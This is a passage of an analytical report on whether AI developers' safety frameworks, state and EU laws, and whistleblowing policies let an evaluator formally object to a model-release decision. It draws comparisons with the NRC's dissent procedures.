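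These are only examples, and the code connects them with "and/or", so a company could say that it promotes a healthy culture in other ways. "Allowing" a challenge doesn't commit the company to much either, since a manager who briefly listens to an evaluator and then overrules her has arguably allowed one.

The example about retaliation is more generous than California's law in one respect. It describes a company that does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities work-related information about systemic risks, if the person has reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. The evaluator would easily meet this standard if she were confident that her test results were accurate, even if she were unsure how dangerous the model is. But the code is voluntary, so it does not give her a right to sue.

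Companies that follow the code must also send a model report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. In it, they justify accepting the risk, describe the conditions that would invalidate that justification and explain how they decided to proceed. They must say whether outsiders influenced the decision, but they don't have to mention disagreement inside the company.

The AI Office would still get much of the evidence behind the evaluator's objection. The company's report must include all test results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The Office receives the report unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. A specialist there could reach the same conclusion as the evaluator without knowing about her.

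The company must send the regulator any available reports from independent evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, so the regulator can read their doubts in their own words. The regulator hears an employee's doubts only if the company passes them on or the employee goes to the authorities herself.

### Whistleblowing under the EU's AI Act

The EU's whistleblower directive (2019/1937) protects people who report certain breaches of EU law that they discover through their work. Since August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors as well as employees. It requires companies with at least 50 workers to run an internal reporting channel and generally give feedback within three months.

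The evaluator would again have to find a breach, and a mistaken judgment does not obviously break the law. She could argue that the assessment was so poor that the company failed in its duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk. This argument would be easier to make if the company had ignored her results than if it had discussed them and disagreed.

The experts who led drafting of the code's safety chapter were not satisfied with the existing protections. In a statement published with the final text, they recommended a dedicated AI Office channel with anonymous communication, response deadlines, and clear rules on trade secrets and public disclosure. The Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025.

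### METR's example of a company text

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company might turn the code into commitments. METR wrote it in the voice of an imaginary developer, based it mainly on the code, and added requirements from California. METR says the draft does not represent what it would recommend if those rules did not exist.

The imaginary company promotes a healthy risk culture by doing "all of the following", whereas the code's "and/or" lets companies choose among the measures. These include "enabling clear communication and challenges of risk-relevant decisions". The company also promises regular anonymous staff surveys and a well-designed whistleblower policy that covers breaches of the framework. It says it will not use confidentiality agreements to stop employees from disclosing concerns about systemic risk. The monthly updates and quarterly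 reports to directors come from California's law.

According to the section on responsibilities, the company has independent experts answer questions about its models at least once a quarter, such as whether the models have reached dangerous thresholds or will soon. Employees can comment anonymously on the resulting report, and the company encourages them to flag "important inaccuracies or additional safety concerns". The company then shares the report privately with its board and with government bodies.

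The evaluator could write that she thinks the latest model has crossed the biological-weapons threshold, without having to accuse anyone of breaking a rule. But it is unclear whether her comment would go to the board with the report, and the company does not promise to answer it. A quarterly report could also come out well after the launch.

The imaginary company would keep detailed descriptions of its evaluations, including the results, for at least ten years after a model's release. It would also track key decisions in the risk assessment. Someone investigating an accident later could therefore find the evaluator's data, and probably the executive's decision, but perhaps not the evaluator's objection. METR could have fixed this by adding a sentence that commits the company to keep written objections with the decision and answer them before release.

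A footnote in the draft mentions a precedent for publishing an internal review. In 2025, Anthropic released a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, along with an internal review of the report and an independent one by METR. An internal review differs from an individual's dissent, but publishing it shows that a company can let outsiders see how its own staff assess its safety arguments.

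### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally protected employees and contractors who raised safety concerns with the developer or the state's attorney general. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026 that removed all of these protections, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk also lists the lack of whistleblower protections as a difference between the final law and California's.

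The amended law takes effect in January 2027 and copies California's requirement to describe internal governance. It also gives a new state office broad power to make rules and to consider further reporting or publication requirements. In principle, the office could use this power to ask companies about internal dissent.

New York's general whistleblower law already covers serious dangers to the public as well as violations of law, which limits the effect of losing the staff section. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the law can apply to significant harm to even one person.

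The Illinois General Assembly kept the staff protections in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. The Act's definition of covered employees, anonymous process, monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors are almost identical to California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but companies have until 2028 to publish a compliant framework.

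From 2028, large developers must also hire independent auditors every year. The auditors will check compliance with the framework rules and assess internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have enough authority. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. If a company's framework included a procedure for objections, auditors could check whether the company was following it. Otherwise, they may have no particular reason to ask about disagreements.

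The evaluator would be better protected under Illinois's older Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 amends. That law already protects any employee who believes in good faith that an employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. She can tell a supervisor, a senior officer, a board member or a government agency, and she does not have to estimate casualties or work on risk. Good faith is also an easier standard to meet than California's reasonable cause, although a vague wish for a second opinion might not count as belief in a danger.

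### Where the evaluator works

An evaluator's legal protection also depends on where they work. The Institute for Law & AI explains that California's whistleblower protections apply only to people employed under California law. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, and Microsoft and Amazon are headquartered in Washington State. A company could therefore be subject to SB 53 while the person testing its models had no right to sue under it. An evaluator in London would have to rely mainly on British whistleblowing law, which covers dangers to health and safety.

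A federal law would remove the differences within the United States. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties, would protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that this standard is considerably broader than California's, and that courts have not required employees to wait for a catastrophe before speaking up.

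That difference would matter most to employees worried about smaller harms. The evaluator would still need a reasonable belief that the danger was real, so the bill might not help her if she was unsure how to read her results. If she sued and proved retaliation, she could get her job back with double back pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a page that tracks the bill. The advocacy group AIWI wants Congress to go further and protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is serious and imminent.

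The bill went to a Senate committee on the day Grassley introduced it, and LegisLetter listed no further action as of June 2026. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, this time covering contractors as well. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote. *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported in mid-September that no vote on AI regulation was expected soon. The original bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

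## How outside reviewers rate the companies' reporting policies

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gives Google DeepMind a C- for governance and accountability, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. It does not cover Microsoft or Amazon. The reviewers looked mainly at whistleblowing policies. Their evidence includes statements from Google DeepMind and Meta, absent from the frameworks, that staff can report a credible safety concern even if nobody has broken a rule.

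### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute published the latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. Its staff collected public documents and survey answers on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted them under 37 indicators. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, then graded the companies in six subject areas. Each expert graded only some of the areas and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The published grades are averages of the experts' grades.

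The institute chose companies partly by how their models ranked in April 2026 on Arena, a public leaderboard, so the absence of Microsoft and Amazon is not evidence of how they treat their staff. The institute cites Microsoft as an example of a large company that is open about its internal whistleblowing system.

Three of the four indicators under governance and accountability concern whistleblowing: how much of its policy a company publishes, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. The fourth is the company's legal structure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gives the earlier grades for comparison.

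| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (highest grade) | B- | B |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C- |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| xAI | D | F |

Because the experts set their own weights, readers can't tell how much of a grade comes from whistleblowing policies. Anthropic's grade may have benefited from its unusual ownership structure, which is meant to put safety ahead of profit but has little to do with whether an evaluator can object to a decision.

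xAI did not answer the institute's survey in 2026, after answering the previous one, and its lower grade may partly reflect that. The grade does not reflect two later events. Devin Kim sued xAI six days after the institute stopped collecting evidence, and the version of xAI's framework without the staff provisions took effect three weeks after that.

### What the companies say about their channels

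The Future of Life Institute's survey has sixteen questions on whistleblowing. Google DeepMind skipped them in 2026, saying nothing had changed since the previous year, so its latest answers are in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), as are xAI's. Meta answered in 2026.

| Topic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published text | Google's code of conduct | A summary in Meta's code of conduct | None |
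| Safety concerns that break no rule | Covered | Covered | Not listed |
| Who receives reports | Board, ethics officer, compliance, legal, human resources, an outside party or the authorities | Under the planned protocol, the two officials who decide on models and the compliance team | Managers, legal, human resources or the authorities |
| Anonymous reports | Yes, with technical protection such as a hotline | Yes, under the planned protocol | Yes, with no technical protection specified |
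| Investigations of senior managers | Need no management approval | Need no management approval | Need no management approval |

The answers on safety concerns matter most to the evaluator who believes her company has underrated a model's biological risks but has no violation to report. Google's code of conduct invites reports of violations, but Google DeepMind said in the survey that its whistleblowing policy also explicitly covers "credible safety concerns that may not violate specific policies". Meta chose the same answer, so its general policy appears to be broader than the protocol it is developing for its AI framework. At either company, she could apparently report that a model is more dangerous than the executive thinks.

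This is encouraging but weak evidence. The companies only selected the wording from a list the institute wrote. Outsiders can't read the policies to see what counts as credible, and an investigator might take the executive's word that the evaluator has misread the results.

Both companies also said they cover reports of pressure to compromise safety standards or suppress safety concerns. If a manager told the evaluator to tone down her write-up, a complaint about that would be much simpler than one about the scientific disagreement.

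xAI selected only violations of laws and regulations. That is odd, because its August 2025 framework had promised a way to report anonymously that the company was not following the framework. xAI may have planned a separate channel for those reports, or not yet set one up.

Google DeepMind and Meta list the same groups as protected from retaliation, including current and former employees, contractors, research partners, suppliers with access to company systems, and anyone who helps a whistleblower. The list covers more people than California's frontier AI law, which leaves out contractors.

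Google DeepMind gives the most detail about what happens to a report. It says its whistleblowing team includes AI experts and can hire outside experts without management's approval, so someone who understands biology could examine an evaluator's results. It also says it acknowledges reports within 7 days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90. If it misses a deadline, the employee can go to more senior people in the company or to regulators.

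Meta says its investigators can consult Meta's AI experts in confidence. But if the concern involves a specialized question about biological weapons, those experts might be the colleagues who disagreed with the employee who raised it.

### Scores for the policies

The institute's staff, rather than the expert panel, scored each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria. They took most of these from international standards and the EU's whistleblower directive, and added some specific to AI. Google averaged 5.6, just behind Anthropic's 5.7. Meta averaged 4.7 and xAI 1.0.

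Some of the 29 points would make a practical difference to the evaluator:

| Point | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for reporting breaches of the safety framework | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Separate channel for reports about senior executives | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Anonymous reporting that allows two-way communication | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feedback within three months | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Appeal against the outcome | 5 | 0 | 0 |
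| Statement that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements can't block safety reports | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Regular training | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Without two-way communication, an investigator with questions about an anonymous technical report may have to rely on the people the evaluator disagrees with.

Of the nine companies, only Google earned points for an appeal process. The institute does not say who would hear an appeal.

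A zero may mean only that the institute found no information. For example, all nine companies scored zero for a secure system of documentation and for a policy on how long they keep reports, but at least some of them probably keep proper files. The scores also don't always match the survey. Google's 2 for feedback seems inconsistent with its answer that it reaches an outcome within 90 days, and the institute does not explain the difference.

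The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Companies*, the web page of a campaign to get whistleblowing policies published, cites an evaluation in the Netherlands that ranked Google among the bottom three of more than 70 companies for their whistleblowing systems. The Future of Life Institute rated Google much more favorably, but its score depends heavily on Google's account of itself, and the institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims.

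The institute also has strong views about the industry. When the latest index came out, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). These views are another reason not to read much into a difference of a point or two. They don't make the scores wrong, and the panel's grades are separate from those scores.

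### Meta's non-disparagement agreement

Meta received reasonable scores for its written policy, but the reviewers marked it down for its treatment of critics. Their main example was Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook who wrote *Careless People*, a memoir about the company.

Meta says Wynn-Williams broke a non-disparagement agreement she signed when she left. It took her to arbitration and won an emergency ruling that bars her from promoting the book or disparaging Meta. She faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. In June 2026 the Guardian reported that her lawyer said he was also prevented from promoting the book. The reviewers said they lowered Meta's grade for "actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement" and for other cases of suppressing dissent. The institute also notes that the US National Labor Relations Board found some of Meta's earlier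 non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses illegal.

Wynn-Williams's case differs from the evaluator's because she published a book after leaving and was not contesting a finding about an AI model. An evaluator who raises doubts with the Director of Alignment and Risk does not obviously risk a $50,000 fine.

The case could still affect what she does later. If Meta overrules her and she resigns, the company might offer her an agreement with a similar clause. If she signs, she may feel unable to speak publicly about the model, even if it turns out to be dangerous. Meta could reduce that fear by stating that it will never use such agreements to stop people from disclosing safety concerns. Its score of zero on this point suggests that the institute found no such statement.

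The institute's evidence on Google DeepMind includes the case of an AI engineer who says Google unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military work for Israel. Google disputes his account and denies that it fired him for his opinions. In another case, a senior sales employee at Google UK said the company had retaliated against her for reporting a manager's sexual misconduct. A judge dismissed all three of her claims, so her case is weak evidence of retaliation.

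None of these disputes was about whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. A company could be hostile to political protest and still welcome scientific disagreement, or the reverse. An anonymous staff survey would be more informative. The institute's own standard for a healthy culture is that at least 70% of staff agree in such a survey they can raise safety concerns without fear, but it reports no such survey from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

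### Scores for the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve frameworks, including those of all five companies covered here, against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each company a percentage score on each criterion, with supporting quotes and a suggested improvement.

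The median framework scored 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, scored 34%. A company that, for each criterion, adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks would score 54%.

Risk governance had the widest gap between the median and this imaginary company, at 20% against 75%. This category covers decision-making, people who advise or challenge the decision-makers, audits, board oversight, risk culture and openness. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could close the gap by borrowing practices from other industries, whereas analyzing AI risks partly depends on science that is still being developed. A procedure for staff objections is one practice they could borrow, since the NRC already has one.

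The study is most specific about the lack of independent oversight. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in any detail. Microsoft scored 25% for mentioning a related role, and the other four companies covered here apparently scored zero. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. The researchers also found it unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto.

The 2026 index points to the same problem. Its reviewers found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. They said xAI had no defined decision-making authority and that Meta's framework gave the board no power over deployment. This confirmation is only partly independent, because the index's section on safety frameworks uses SaferAI's criteria and evidence, though the index's own panel assigns the grades.

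Stelling and colleagues gave credit for written commitments without judging their quality or whether companies kept them, so a company with excellent but unwritten practices would score badly. Some commitments have changed since the study appeared in December 2025. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have replaced the frameworks that were current that autumn, and only Amazon's appears to be unchanged. The scores for staff reporting are probably too low for Meta, which has since added its planned protocol, and too high for xAI, which has dropped its promises.

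METR compared the same companies' frameworks that December but did not score them. It looked for nine common elements, including accountability, which it defined as an intention to set up internal and external oversight that encourages the company to carry out its framework properly. METR found accountability in all twelve frameworks, but capability thresholds in only nine.

METR's definition of accountability is broad enough to cover measures as different as Anthropic's process for reporting noncompliance and Amazon's rule that senior leaders must review test results. The definition also concerns whether a company follows its framework, and in the evaluator's case the company does. A company can therefore meet the definition without giving the evaluator any way to object.

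### The campaign to publish whistleblowing policies

The Whistleblowing International Network's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (30 July 2025) reported the launch of the campaign by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). Of the six companies AIWI examined, only OpenAI had published its policy, after revelations about its restrictive non-disparagement clauses. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI were among the five that had not. AIWI did not examine Microsoft or Amazon.

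Anthropic has since published a policy for reporting breaches of its framework. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published theirs by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. In its survey, the institute asks companies with private policies to explain why they are private. Meta answered that all its personnel can read the policy and that its code of conduct contains a summary, but it did not explain why outsiders can't read the full policy.

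AIWI argues that these policies contain no trade secrets and that companies in other industries, including the brewer Heineken and the chip-equipment maker ASML, routinely publish theirs. Publication would let the evaluator find out whether a policy covers professional disagreement without asking the legal department and possibly drawing attention to herself.

A company can't count on a reporting channel to bring objections to light if its evaluators don't know it exists. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of leading AI companies and reports that a large share did not know about or understand their company's reporting system. One respondent to its anonymous survey expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. AIWI's campaign page gives no figures, and people who talk to a whistleblowing group may be more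 worried than their colleagues.

AIWI also wants companies to publish outcomes, such as how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous, and how often people suffer retaliation. None of the six companies in AIWI's comparison did so. A 2020 George Washington University study cited by AIWI examined nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 US companies. It linked higher numbers of reports with fewer government fines and lawsuits, so more reports need not be a bad sign.

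The Information reported that a company responded to the campaign by sending AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* quotes AIWI describing the letter as coming from an AI company. Neither source names the company, so the letter can't be attributed to any of the five.

### Questions the reviewers did not ask

The reviewers mostly measured how companies handle whistleblowing. None of the Future of Life Institute's sixteen survey questions covers whether an employee can contest a determination, whether the people approving a release would be told of the objection, or whether the company would keep the objection with the decision. The 29 points for scoring policies come closer because they include appeals and documentation, but those items concern how the company handles a whistleblower's report.

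A company could therefore earn full marks on all 29 points and still release a model without telling the responsible executives that one of its evaluators objected. The NRC designed its procedure for professional disagreements, but the procedure would lose points because it does not accept anonymous objections.

The SaferAI study's criteria on people who challenge decision-makers are closer to what the evaluator needs. In risk management, these are usually people whose job is to question decisions. They could take up her case, but a company could appoint them without giving her any right to be heard.

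The institute could learn more by asking in its next survey whether each company keeps written staff objections with its determinations and shows them to the people approving the release. Google DeepMind and Meta have answered its detailed questions about whistleblowing, so they might well answer this one.

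## What can be inferred when a framework is silent

None of the five companies publishes a procedure for recording an evaluator's dissent, which makes it less likely that they have one. How much less likely depends on what share of companies with such a procedure would publish it, which outsiders don't know. It is also unclear how much a written rule would help. Research on corporate hotlines and on the NRC's dissent procedures suggests that employees use formal channels, but that many who formally dissent believe it hurt them.

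### Reasons to read little into an omission

A framework is a summary for outsiders, and companies leave most of their internal rules out of it. Company-wide policies apply to evaluators whether or not the framework repeats them. Google DeepMind's framework mentions no reporting channel, for example, but the company told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing policy covers credible safety concerns even when no rule has been broken. If that answer is accurate, it would be wrong to infer from the framework that staff have no such channel.

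The NRC (2014) reported that an informal conversation is enough in the vast majority of disagreements. An evaluator who changes a manager's mind this way leaves no trace in any document, and a company where this happens often may see little point in writing a formal objection procedure. Its lawyers may also prefer to leave one out, since California can penalize a large developer for breaking its own framework.

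Stelling and colleagues accept that their scores could underrate a company with strong but unwritten practices. They still think companies should document these practices publicly, because a framework is supposed to let outsiders hold the company to account.

Outsiders can't check whether a company has a healthy habit of internal debate. Even the NRC can't count the disagreements its staff settle informally, whose number "is not measurable" according to *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal review of the agency's two dissent procedures. Informal debate is also of limited use to the evaluator in the running example, who has already argued her case and lost.

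Company-wide policies are a doubtful substitute, because companies design them mainly to handle misconduct. Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), which AIWI cited, examined nearly two million corporate whistleblowing reports. Personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination made up 54.9% of the reports, business integrity 15.7%, misuse of company assets 11.8% and workplace safety 8.1%. The hotline company that supplied the data had no category for disputes over expert judgment.

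NAVEX's latest benchmark, the *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2026), gives a median of 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025. At that rate, a company with 5,000 employees would receive about 80 reports a year, and more than half would probably be about personnel matters. The evaluator's report on how to interpret a biology test would be among those 80.

### Reasons to treat the omission as a gap

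Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgment, and the executives who decide work for a company that earns money by releasing models. Even honest people tend to find the convenient reading of an ambiguous result more persuasive, usually without noticing.

Stelling and colleagues point out that other high-risk industries separate the people who assess risks from the people who make decisions, to help keep commercial pressure from overriding safety. A rule for staff objections would partly substitute for that separation and take little effort to adopt. The executive would still make the decision but would have to respond to objections from the person who ran the tests.

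The omission also affects anyone who reads the company's safety reports. If a company reports that a model is below the biological-weapons threshold, readers can't tell whether the evaluators all agreed or several objected, and the company has little reason to disclose the objections.

In theory, readers could solve this problem by assuming the worst when a company is silent. Companies whose evaluators all agreed would then say so, and only those with disputes would stay silent. But people don't seem to be this skeptical, at least in the laboratory. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple game in which one player had private information and chose whether to reveal it to another. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players were not skeptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated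 feedback.

Readers of safety reports get almost no feedback, since they rarely learn afterwards whether staff disagreed. A release decision is much more complicated than the game, and a company can have innocent reasons for omitting a dispute. But the experiment suggests that readers may be judging companies too favorably when a report mentions no disagreement.

A missing rule does not show that anyone objected or that the company ignored objections. Disclosure might also be less informative than it sounds. Suppose twelve evaluators review a safe model, and each independently has a 10% chance of objecting. At least one will object about 72% of the time. If the company disclosed only that "an evaluator disagreed", it would have to say so for most of its safe models, and readers would soon stop paying attention.

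So a useful disclosure would need to include roughly how many evaluators disagreed and why. The problem is smaller inside the company, where the executive and any later investigator can read the objection and judge its merits.

### Whether a dissent procedure is more than a formality

A company could also publish an excellent procedure that its employees understand they are not supposed to use. In a focus group described in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC and Safety Culture*, one NRC employee said of the agency's nonconcurrence process that "the unwritten policy … is you will not — not concur."

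The NRC has evaluated its procedures unusually often, and the results vary a lot. Its 2014 assessment covered the differing professional opinion, the procedure for objecting to positions the agency has already adopted. Staff had filed 28 since 2004. The agency surveyed the 12 people who had filed one and still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said management had heard their views, and eight thought the panel was knowledgeable and independent. Seven said the process had added value to the final decision, and six had received an award.

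These results are good, but they come from only nine people, and the survey left out anyone who had filed an objection and then quit. In a separate survey of the whole agency, 15% of employees said they would be unwilling to use the procedure. In answer to another question, 18% said they worried it could affect their careers and 46% were unsure.

Staff who had used nonconcurrence, the closer match for an objection before a release, were much less happy. According to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014), 75% of those who answered a 2013 survey said they had received poor performance reviews after objecting, and 63% felt excluded from work activities. Only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding.

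People who lose an argument may blame it for a bad review they would have received anyway, and the survey had no comparison group. But the NRC's inspector general substantiated several of the complaints about reviews. The problem seems to have lasted. In a 2000 audit, *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program*, the inspector general had already found a strong belief among staff that filing an objection would harm their careers. Utility Dive reported that in a 2016 survey, every respondent who had used the differing professional opinion procedure felt excluded from work and passed over for advancement.

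The procedures still have value. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* called that process a valuable tool that the agency generally carried out as intended but could improve. In Harrison's interviews, managers, staff and outsiders widely agreed that the agency should keep both procedures even if they never changed a decision, because staff deserve a formal way to express their views and get a response.

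Harrison collected more than 400 concerns about the two procedures. Employees who had filed objections mostly doubted that the procedures worked, while the managers who ruled on objections mostly complained about how much time the procedures took. An AI company that adopted a similar procedure should probably expect the same split.

These evaluations show that a technical organization can run a dissent procedure for decades, and that putting the procedure in writing does not stop people from fearing reprisal. They can't show whether it has prevented an accident, because none of them compared the safety of decisions made with and without one.

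### Lawsuits and candor

Written objections can be used against a company in court. If somebody used a model to build a weapon, the victims' lawyers would want every document in which an evaluator had warned of that risk. Stubben and Welch note that managers may see an internal reporting system as "a digital paper trail that could be subpoenaed in litigation". A legal department worried about this might encourage evaluators to phone instead of writing, which would leave the people deciding on the release with less information.

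Stubben and Welch's finding that companies with more internal reports had fewer fines and lawsuits is somewhat reassuring on this point. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), their summary of an earlier version that drew on more than 900 companies, gives effect sizes. These compare companies whose use of the system differed by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much companies vary.

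| Period after the reports | Pending lawsuits | Total settlements |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

If internal reports mainly helped plaintiffs, one would expect the opposite pattern. The researchers also found no sign that companies whose systems received more reports had more employees going to regulators.

However, these are correlations. Companies that received more reports also tended to be older and more profitable, and those with weak corporate governance tended to use their systems less. Good management could explain both the extra reports and the smaller legal bills, although the researchers controlled for related factors. Every company in the sample already had a reporting system from the same vendor. The study therefore compares heavy use with light use and can't show what happens when a company introduces a system.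 The researchers also couldn't read the text of any report.

The main limitation is that few of the reports can have resembled the evaluator's objection. A harassment complaint lets a company fix a problem before it grows, but an objection that the executive overrules stays on record. It could matter enormously in a lawsuit over a catastrophe, even if internal reports reduce legal costs on average.

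Publishing dissent carries a different risk, which is that people may become less willing to disagree. The US Federal Reserve began releasing transcripts of its interest-rate meetings in the 1990s. Alan Greenspan, then its chair, had described to a congressional committee how freely members tested and rejected ideas in private. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used records of the deliberations and found that publication made members less likely to dissent from the chair. Hansen, McMahon and Prat, in *Greater transparency at the Fed has led to better informed, though sterile*, applied computational linguistics to the deliberations and found that debate became better informed but also more sterile.

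An AI company could disclose an objection without naming anyone, unlike a Federal Reserve transcript, which identifies each speaker, but that might not protect a member of a small team. The NRC once refused to release survey answers from staff who had used its dissent procedures, partly because the public could work out what an individual thought if "all" or none of them had given a particular answer. It argued that releasing the answers would discourage candor in future surveys. If a company has five biology evaluators and reports that most of them objected, their colleagues will have a good idea who did.

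Some evidence also favors openness. Harrison, who looked at dissent procedures in other organizations, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration improved its survey results by making differing opinions much more visible. Perhaps employees worry less about dissenting when they can see that others have done it.

The risk to candor is therefore a better argument against publishing dissent than against keeping it on file. A company could file the evaluator's signed objection with the determination and publish only a short, unsigned summary. The file could still become public in a lawsuit, but that is already true of her emails.

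### The cost in time

Nonconcurrence cases at the NRC historically took 59 business days, according to Nuclear News, and the 2000 audit found that some differing professional opinions had gone on for years. In the ADVANCE Act, Congress told the agency to keep each dissent's effect on schedules proportionate to its safety significance. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) similarly recommended faster handling and ways to settle disputes without escalating them.

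In 2018, Harrison proposed a way to save time without making it harder to object. Anyone eligible could still file, but a manager could settle a repeated objection without convening a panel, and a simple new issue might need only one reviewer instead of three. An AI company could sort objections the same way. A complaint about the wording of a report might need a reply within a day, while a claim that the biology tests had missed something would justify calling in another expert.

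A review can also continue after the decision is made. In 2018, the NRC's rules let a manager with a "compelling reason" sign a disputed document before the review of a nonconcurrence was finished. An AI company with a similar rule could launch a model on schedule and continue the review afterwards. This could work for a model the company runs on its own servers, because it could restrict access if the evaluator turned out to be right. It would be a poor safeguard for a model whose weights anyone can download, since the company could not get them back.

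### A worked example

*The numbers in this example are invented and are not estimates for any company.* Suppose half of all AI companies have a real process for handling staff objections, 60% of those companies publish it, and 10% of the rest publish a false claim to have one.

Out of 100 companies, 50 have a real process, of which 30 publish it and 20 stay silent. Of the 50 without one, 5 publish an empty claim and 45 stay silent. So 20 of the 65 silent companies have a real process, and learning that a company is silent lowers the chance that it has one from 50% to about 31%.

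The answer depends heavily on the publishing rates:

| Companies with a process that publish it | Companies without one that claim one | Chance of a real process if silent | Chance of a real process if published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 31% | 86% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 20% | 10% | 47% | 67% |
| 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |

Silence is strong evidence that a company has no process if nearly every company with one publishes it, and very weak evidence if few do. In the last row, companies with and without a process are equally likely to publish a claim to have one, so neither silence nor a published claim is evidence either way.

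People who disagree about what silence means may be assuming different rates of publication. Someone who thinks frameworks are brief summaries expects few companies to publish their procedures, as in the third row. Someone who thinks a company would want credit for a good procedure expects a rate closer to the one in the second row.

The result also depends on the reader's initial estimate. At the original publishing rates, learning that a company was silent would lower an estimate of 80% to 64% and an estimate of 20% to 10%.

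The silence of all five companies does not settle whether any one of them has an objection process. Under the original numbers, 65% of companies would be silent, and five chosen independently would all be silent only about 12% of the time, so those numbers may be a poor fit. Perhaps half of companies have a process but only 20% of those publish it. Or perhaps only 10% of companies have a process and 60% of those publish it. The first case would make 90% of companies silent and the second 94%, so either could easily produce five silent companies. But the chance that any one silent company has a process is about 44% in the first case and 4% in the second.

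Finding more silent frameworks would not help a reader choose between those two explanations. Companies also borrow from each other's frameworks, so five omissions are weaker evidence than five independent ones would be. The reader needs a different kind of evidence, such as an auditor's findings or a company's answer to a direct question.

### When a company removes a provision

A company that has never published a provision may not have thought of it. That can't explain the silence of a company that published one and later removed it, as xAI did with its promise of anonymous reporting. Such a company may have closed the reporting channel, moved the text to another document, cut it on legal advice or dropped it by accident in a rewrite.

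The reader also starts with a different estimate. In the first row of the table, a published claim raises the chance that a company has a real process to 86%. Suppose a company that still has its process drops the text from a new version 10% of the time, while a company without one drops it 60% of the time. A reader who sees the text disappear should then lower the estimate from 86% to 50%.

That is a bigger fall than the one from 50% to 31% for a company that never published anything, but it ends at a higher figure. So a removal can lower the probability of a process more than an omission does, yet still leave the company that removed its text more likely to have one. With other invented rates, the order could reverse. If companies with a working process almost never dropped the text, a removal would be strong evidence that a company had no such process.

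A framework's silence would be much easier to interpret if the company explained it. Stelling and colleagues lowered Google DeepMind's score for advice and challenge after the company removed the names of its councils. But they acknowledged that a company can simplify its public text while improving its internal practice, and that outsiders can't easily tell whether this has happened without a change log and reasons. Anthropic, by contrast, published extensive reasoning when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, so readers don't have to guess at its reasons, even if they disagree with them.

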